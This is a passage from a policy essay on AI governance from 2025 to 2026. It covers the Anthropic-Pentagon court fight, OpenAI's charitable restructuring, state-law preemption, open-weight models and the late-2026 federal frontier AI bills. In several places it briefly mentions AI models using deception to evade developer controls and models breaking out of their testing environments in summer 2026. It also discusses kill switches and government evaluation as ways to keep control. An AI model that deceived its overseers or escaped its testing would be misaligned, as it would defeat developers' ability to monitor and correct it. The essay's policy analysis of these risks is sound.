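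Hegseth had used two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company. But the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains, and it could reject Anthropic's terms without trying to ruin the company.

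On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working when the military needs it, even with good intentions. The majority wrote that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law targeted sabotage and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

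This case should be uncomfortable for someone who thinks unaccountable AI companies are the main problem. Amodei is unelected, and if a private company can decide which lawful operations an army may carry out, it has a kind of power that democracies normally keep from their suppliers. A rifle maker doesn't get to approve a soldier's targets. It also can't change how the rifle behaves in next year's version, whereas Anthropic trains each new Claude model and could make it more restrictive.

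But the argument about coups supports the opposite conclusion. A government that wants to watch everyone, or to use force without soldiers who might refuse, needs someone to supply the AI, and suppliers are among the last people whose cooperation it still needs. "Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. American agencies can already buy some location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much cheaper to turn them into a detailed picture of someone's life. The government's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what was lawful.

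How much power the company's veto gives it depends on whether it has competitors. In 2026 the Pentagon could switch to another company's model, so Anthropic's refusal delayed the military and cost it money but didn't stop it from using AI. If one company owned the only superintelligence, the same clause would give its directors something close to command of the army, without anyone breaking the law. Henderson's warning shows how the opposite can also happen. If the government can blacklist any supplier that refuses its terms, having several suppliers provides little protection, because they will all learn to comply.

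Anthropic's two prohibitions also show why Lazar and Nelson's question matters. The company, not the public, chose what to prohibit. Its surveillance clause protected only Americans from mass surveillance. Its stated objection to autonomous weapons was that the models weren't reliable enough, which would matter less as they improved, whereas many AI ethics critics think a machine should never decide to kill someone. People can support Anthropic's refusal and still think that it protected too little, or that the company shouldn't have been the one to decide.

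Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot. It points to two dangers at once, because any limit on the state or on the company's veto left the other party freer to act. A general opposition to concentrated power is not enough to decide which side to take in that situation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory would only protect Anthropic's right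 to refuse without punishment. Unless Congress banned this, the Pentagon could still buy AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons from a company more willing to sell it for those uses.

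## Policies that unite the critics and policies that divide them

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon forced opponents of concentrated power to choose between two powerful parties. Most policies are easier to judge. One can ask whether a policy would spread control over AI or concentrate it, and whether it would make a misaligned system less likely or easier to stop. AI ethics critics and AI safety critics campaign together most easily when a policy helps on one count and does little harm on the other.

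### Holding OpenAI to its charitable purpose

OpenAI was founded as a charity. When it needed investors in 2019, it set up a company that the charity controlled, capped the investors' profits and reserved anything above the cap for the charity. In December 2024 it proposed turning that company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. The charity would have kept some shares but lost control.

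In April 2025 a group of lawyers, economists, AI researchers and former OpenAI staff asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Their open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), makes an argument from charity law:

1. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose.
2. A charity's directors may not do anything that clearly threatens its purpose.
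3. Control over a leading AI company serves this purpose better than any amount of money could.
4. The directors therefore can't give up control, whatever the price.

The letter compares the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control over the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

In its defence, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that it had changed its structure over the years to pursue its mission while competing with for-profit companies. If it fell behind them, the charity would control something that no longer mattered much. The letter answers that this assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI first. It gives reasons to doubt that assumption, including rushed safety tests and the broken promise of computing power for the Superalignment team. It also points out that OpenAI's main difference from its competitors was the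 legal duty it now wanted to drop.

The argument doesn't depend on how AGI might cause harm, so people with different fears could sign. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, as well as Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed after the "Stochastic Parrots" dispute. Ten signatories had worked at OpenAI, including Nisan Stiennon, who said that the company "may one day build technology that could get us all killed", NBC DFW reported. Hinton was pleased that the campaign didn't involve Elon Musk, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Musk was suing OpenAI over the same change while running a competitor.

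Mitchell signed the letter, but the other best-known AI ethics critics, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, did not. The letter asks officials to hold OpenAI to its goal of AGI that benefits everyone, which is awkward to support for anyone who thinks nobody should be pursuing AGI.

OpenAI gave some ground in May 2025, when it announced that the charity would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October, after the attorneys general had obtained 20 concessions. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with what came before:

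| | 2019–2025 | OpenAI's first proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the charity control? | The company's management | Nothing | Safety and security decisions, and the choice of directors |
| Does the charity govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| What is the charity's stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares later |

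The campaigners called this a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. A committee of the charity's board can now halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. That could help a good deal against misalignment if the committee has enough staff and is willing to use its power.

The agreement does less to address the concentration of power. When OpenAI restructured, the charity's board and the company's board shared all but one of their members, so the charity's directors were mostly supervising themselves. Shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. The charity has a right to extra shares that pays out only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which valued the company at about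 $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would take it to about $5 trillion. The campaigners worry that this right gives the charity a reason to prefer speed when the public needs caution.

In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI's obligations to its mission therefore rest on its agreements with two elected officials, who have to keep enforcing them.

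### The fight over state AI laws

A much broader coalition formed to protect state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of this moratorium argued that companies, especially small ones, can't follow fifty different sets of rules. A Senate committee then made compliance a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

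Opposition was less solid than the vote suggests. Senators had nearly agreed on a compromise five-year version until Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, withdrew her support. By then the measure was certain to lose, and even its main supporter, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

Its supporters tried again later that year but failed to attach a similar measure to a defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It proposed federal audits of frontier labs but would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)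 reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

The draft Great American AI Act was a greater threat to the laws that AI safety critics want than to those that AI ethics critics want. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that the draft covered the development of models, not their use, so state laws on companion chatbots would have survived. But it could have displaced the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how these laws require safety frameworks and incident reports. The federal replacement was weaker on misalignment. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that its definition of a critical safety incident left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls.

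Safety groups nevertheless also used their allies' arguments. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he told reporters that states had already done far more for Americans "on issues like child safety and consumer protections", according to ArcaMax. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but concludes that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

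Federal negotiators then offered different bargains. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of their draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden only new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients. In September, Senate negotiators produced a draft that gave companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but also overrode state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

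Two days after Stan's report, twenty organisations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a joint letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states go further. The letter describes existential risk from AI as plausible, and Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen signed it alongside the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm. Neither AI Now nor Gebru's institute signed, so the coalition joins AI safety groups to consumer and civic campaigners more than to AI ethics researchers.

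Protecting state laws counters the concentration of power, because a company that wins over one government still has to deal with others. It does less about misalignment, because a state can make a lab report a dangerous incident but can't negotiate a slowdown with China. Following several similar laws also costs more than following one, although the three frontier laws put their heaviest duties on large developers, which can afford to comply.

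### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably and strong public support. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

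The statement is short enough for people to support for different reasons. Those who fear misalignment can point to the condition about safety, while those who fear a handful of rulers can point to the condition about public support, which would still block a perfectly obedient superintelligence if voters didn't want its owners to have it. In principle, the statement therefore addresses both thought experiments, about a private firm and a public project.

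Gebru and Bender did not sign the call to ban superintelligence. Their objections to the 2023 pause letter apply here too, since they think treating superintelligence as a real prospect advertises the companies' products and hides who is responsible for them. An AI ethics critic could answer that a ban would stop the companies from pursuing a goal she thinks is harmful. But if superintelligence is a fantasy, the ban would restrict nothing, and the companies could keep selling everything they sell now.

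The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were trying to build superintelligence, didn't sign either. Anthropic's Dario Amodei later signed "Pacing the Frontier", which calls for the means to slow down but not for anyone to stop.

Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House and had not yet joined OpenAI, refused to sign the statement because he feared it would concentrate power. He argued that nobody could show superintelligence to be safe without doing some of the work of building it, so governments would have to approve one place to do that work, and whoever ran it would have a dangerous monopoly. His objection is serious if researchers need to study a near-superintelligent system, but weaker if they can learn enough from less capable models, as most alignment researchers now try to do. Either way, someone would have to inspect large data centres around the world to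 enforce a ban, and the statement doesn't include a plan for who would do this.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a stricter version of the idea in a bill. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that it would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. A permanent ban avoids Ball's problem, since nobody would need an approved laboratory to prepare for lifting it. But it also gives up whatever a safe superintelligence might have done for people.

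### Common demands that need different laws

Both groups want companies to disclose more, pay for the damage they do and stop punishing staff who speak out. They can support the same bill on these subjects, but which group it helps depends on its details.

Critics who say a bill demands too little transparency may mean different things. Gebru and her co-authors want companies to publish what data they trained a model on, so that artists can find their stolen work and researchers can look for bias. AI safety critics want test results and reports of models escaping their controls. State legislators have mostly chosen the second kind of disclosure. After California's governor vetoed the state's 2024 bill, lawmakers shifted from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and bills in California, New York and Michigan required large developers to publish safety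 and security protocols. A company could comply fully with such a law and still keep its training data secret. Requiring both kinds of disclosure would cost little more, but companies fighting copyright lawsuits would resist it much harder.

The limits of liability affect the two groups differently. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't pay out more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. A careful executive would therefore spend about a hundredth as much on prevention as the expected damage would justify. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. This is why AI safety critics also want rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

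AI ethics critics have the opposite difficulty, because many present harms are small for each person and hard to prove. If a hiring program unfairly rejects a million people and costs each of them $200, the total is $200 million, but few will hire a lawyer or even learn why they were rejected. Class actions and a right to an explanation would help these applicants more than a high limit on damages.

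The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework for regulating frontier models. It describes liability for severe harm as the part that would give the other duties real consequences. But the framework states liability only as a principle, so lawmakers would still have to decide what a company must have done wrong to be liable.

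Whistleblower protection causes the least disagreement. It gives nobody new control over AI, and it can help whistleblowers report a discriminatory product as easily as an escaping model, as long as the law covers both. The Great American AI Act included this protection, which both groups wanted, though they disliked the bill for other reasons.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, matched the performance of the frontier labs' closed models in July 2026. American officials began to consider restrictions, and the industry split.

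On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The letter argues that closed models aren't automatically safe, because people can break into or misuse them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", a phrase Amba Kak had used against some of the same companies in 2023. By early August, 235 companies had signed the letter, including OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

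Anthropic didn't sign. In a reply three days later, Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". But he warned that people could use powerful models for cyber attacks or biological weapons, and that authoritarian governments might build better models than America's. He wanted compulsory safety tests and tighter controls on chips.

Both positions suit the companies that hold them. Nvidia sells the chips that downloaded models run on, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free models undercut that business. Scott argues that the open-weights letter would mainly help embed AI more deeply in the economy and public life. He is right that downloading a model doesn't make anyone independent of the companies that supply the hardware. Downloading a model also doesn't reveal its training data, so it meets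 only part of what AI ethics critics ask for.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who don't sell AI models, make the best case for openness in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments should make society more resilient instead of trying to restrict who has powerful AI. The cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling, so more people will be able to do it. A government that wants to stop them has to watch a growing number of developers, and will be tempted to license only a few. That would concentrate power, and it would also weaken resilience because everyone would depend on the same few models and fewer independent experts could look for their flaws.

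They add that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. An email that asks someone to click on a link might be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and why. Spam filters, software patches and checks on orders for synthetic DNA work against attackers whichever model they use, and even if they use none.

The main reply is that nobody can recall released weights. If a company finds that its closed model can help design a virus, it can block those requests the same day. If the model is open, thousands of people may already have copies, and they can remove its safeguards. Resilience also works better against hacking than against engineered disease, because developers can patch software in days or weeks but nobody can patch a human immune system.

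This is an argument for delay more than for permanent secrecy. Suppose there is a 2% chance that six more months of testing would reveal an ability that would cause $50 billion of damage in the wrong hands. Waiting would then save an expected $1 billion, which is worthwhile if six months of public access to the model is worth less than that. But waiting saves almost nothing if someone else has already released a model with the same ability. After Kimi K3, a US rule that stopped only American companies from publishing models at that level would have had little effect on safety and a larger effect on competition.

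The effect on misalignment is harder to judge. If an open model pursued its own goals, no company could switch off every copy. But outside researchers can examine an open model's inner workings, which they can't do with Claude or GPT, and this might help people notice misalignment earlier. The models that broke out of their testing environments in summer 2026 belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, so keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee control over it.

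### Competition between labs or cooperation

Antitrust law is a direct remedy for the concentration that AI ethics critics oppose. In 2023, AI Now and two other groups proposed barring the dominant cloud companies from owning stakes in large commercial AI products. Amazon and Google, for example, would have to give up their stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft its stake in OpenAI.

American officials have been cautious. In its case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department first asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments. Anthropic objected that losing Google's support would hurt its ability to compete, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025.

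Breaking up a frontier lab would create more labs, which might speed up the race that AI safety critics fear. Separating a lab from its cloud company would not add labs, and it would make money and computing power harder to get, which might slow the labs down. AI safety critics and AI ethics critics could therefore both support this separation, though the labs might replace the lost funding by selling shares or turning to Gulf governments.

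Cooperation between labs could ease the race, but it could also turn into a cartel. Permitting cooperation only on named subjects could limit that danger. In July 2026 Senator Adam Schiff and three other members of Congress proposed a bill that would let AI developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), the bill includes protections against anti-competitive behaviour and lets the attorney general go to court to stop abuses. Such a law would let labs warn one another about an attack, but not agree to train smaller models. Getting labs to train smaller models would require a much broader exemption or a public rule.

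### Public computers or a single project

Governments can also pay for computing power. Since 2024, the United States has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computers and data. A larger version could let universities choose more of their own research questions and check the companies' claims.

In 2023, a government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national AI research resource, or about $430 million a year. Microsoft planned to spend nearly 200 times as much, $80 billion, on data centres in its 2025 financial year. The public budget could support research on bias or on how to interpret models, but it couldn't pay for a competitor to Claude. AI Now warned in 2021 that a national resource would buy much of its computing power from the big cloud companies, and so might make universities more dependent on them.

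A modest public research program looks safer with respect to misalignment than a public laboratory big enough to build frontier models. Researchers can learn about a model's hidden goals on a moderate budget, and the larger laboratory would add another competitor to the AI race.

Some AI safety critics want a single international project instead. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. With no competitors, it could take its time, and member states could inspect its work.

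Most AI ethics critics would dislike giving any institution a monopoly over a technology they don't want, and some people who fear superintelligence also object to a monopoly. In 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that Western countries shouldn't merge their AI efforts into one project, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. They were also unsure that merging would slow anyone down, since China might respond by speeding up. A worldwide project that included China would avoid that problem, but if a few members took control of it, the rest of the world would have no alternative.

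| Policy | Effect on power concentration | Effect on misalignment risk | Where the critics stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity control over OpenAI | Reduces it slightly | Reduces it if the safety committee acts | Mostly safety critics, with some support from ethics critics |
| Keeping state AI laws | Reduces it | Depends on the laws | Broad agreement |
| Ban on superintelligence | Prevents the extreme case, but needs a powerful enforcer | Reduces it if enforced worldwide | Safety critics for it, leading ethics critics absent |
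| Disclosure and whistleblower protection | Reduces it | Reduces it | Agreement, except about what to disclose |
| Liability | Reduces it slightly | Reduces it, but too little for the worst cases | Agreement in principle |
| Open weights | Reduces it, except for chips and cloud computing | Helps research, but nobody can recall a dangerous model | Divided within both groups |
| Separating cloud companies from labs | Reduces it | Uncertain, may slow the race | Ethics critics for it, safety critics could join |
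| Cooperation between labs | May increase it | Reduces it if the labs keep their word | Safety critics for it, ethics critics suspicious |
| Public computing for research | Reduces it slightly | Helps a little | Broad support, with doubts about the suppliers |
| A single international project | Increases it greatly | Ends the race, but leaves nobody to correct a mistake | Safety critics divided, ethics critics mostly opposed |

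### The federal bills of late 2026

By early December 2026, shortly before Democrats were due to take over both houses, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier AI. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

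| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Models must meet government safety standards |
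| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

The last row is a considerable victory for the coalition that defended state laws. Trahan's own June draft would have overridden some of those laws for three years, and the July version would have overridden a narrower set. Celeste Maloy of Utah, the only Republican behind any of the current proposals, said she supports the SAFE AI Act partly because it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to add their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

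AI safety critics would get most of what they want from the SAFE AI Act. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which matters because a model can escape or sabotage research even if it is never released. The regulator could also require a company to set limits on how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep people in charge of developing them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the regulator could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other bill deals directly with the danger that AI systems will soon design their successors.

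AI ethics critics would get less from the bills. States could still pass laws on discrimination, surveillance and chatbots, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A hospital could sue the developer if an agent broke into its computers, but a worker who lost a job because a manager used AI as its maker intended probably couldn't. Because the bills address the dangers of frontier models, campaigners would still need other laws to protect data labelers and artists whose work the companies took.

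Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028. Sponsors will also have to reintroduce the bills when the new Congress meets in January, and Trump opposes federal legislation.

All three bills would move a decision from company executives to a government official. Schiff's comes closest to a general licence for frontier AI. Ted Lieu had proposed a narrower bill in July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

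The power to block a model is less dangerous than the power to command its use, because an official who rejects a model can't use it to run an army. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how a government could misuse the power to block. The commerce secretary serves at the president's pleasure, and could find safety problems in the models of a company that refused to help with surveillance while approving a more compliant competitor's models. The technical evidence would often be secret, so outsiders would have trouble telling a sincere decision from a punishment.

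The timing of the SAFE AI Act makes this worse, because the secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost at once, while most of the other measures would come 18 months later. The secretary could therefore halt a model before the law's detailed safety standards were in force. Jacobs's office promises due process and describes the emergency power as limited to serious and immediate danger. Courts could enforce that limit if the final text requires the secretary to publish reasons and lets the company appeal quickly.

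The choice of who tests AI models also shifts power. Private testers need customers, so they may be lenient with the labs that pay them. Government evaluators avoid that conflict, but they give the state inside knowledge of the country's most capable systems. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs to cover. It also warns that an approval rule is only as strong as the agency that enforces it, so an underfunded regulator would have to approve models without adequate review or delay them all.

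Even a fair regulator would mostly restrain companies, but the coup scenarios that worry Forethought's researchers mostly involve heads of government. A law that stops companies from releasing a dangerous model but lets the military use any model it likes would not reduce the risk of such a coup. In March 2026 Axios reported that Schiff was writing a separate bill to limit the government's use of AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, possibly as part of a defence bill. If Congress passes the power to block models without such limits, the government will have more control over the labs but be no more accountable for its own use of AI.
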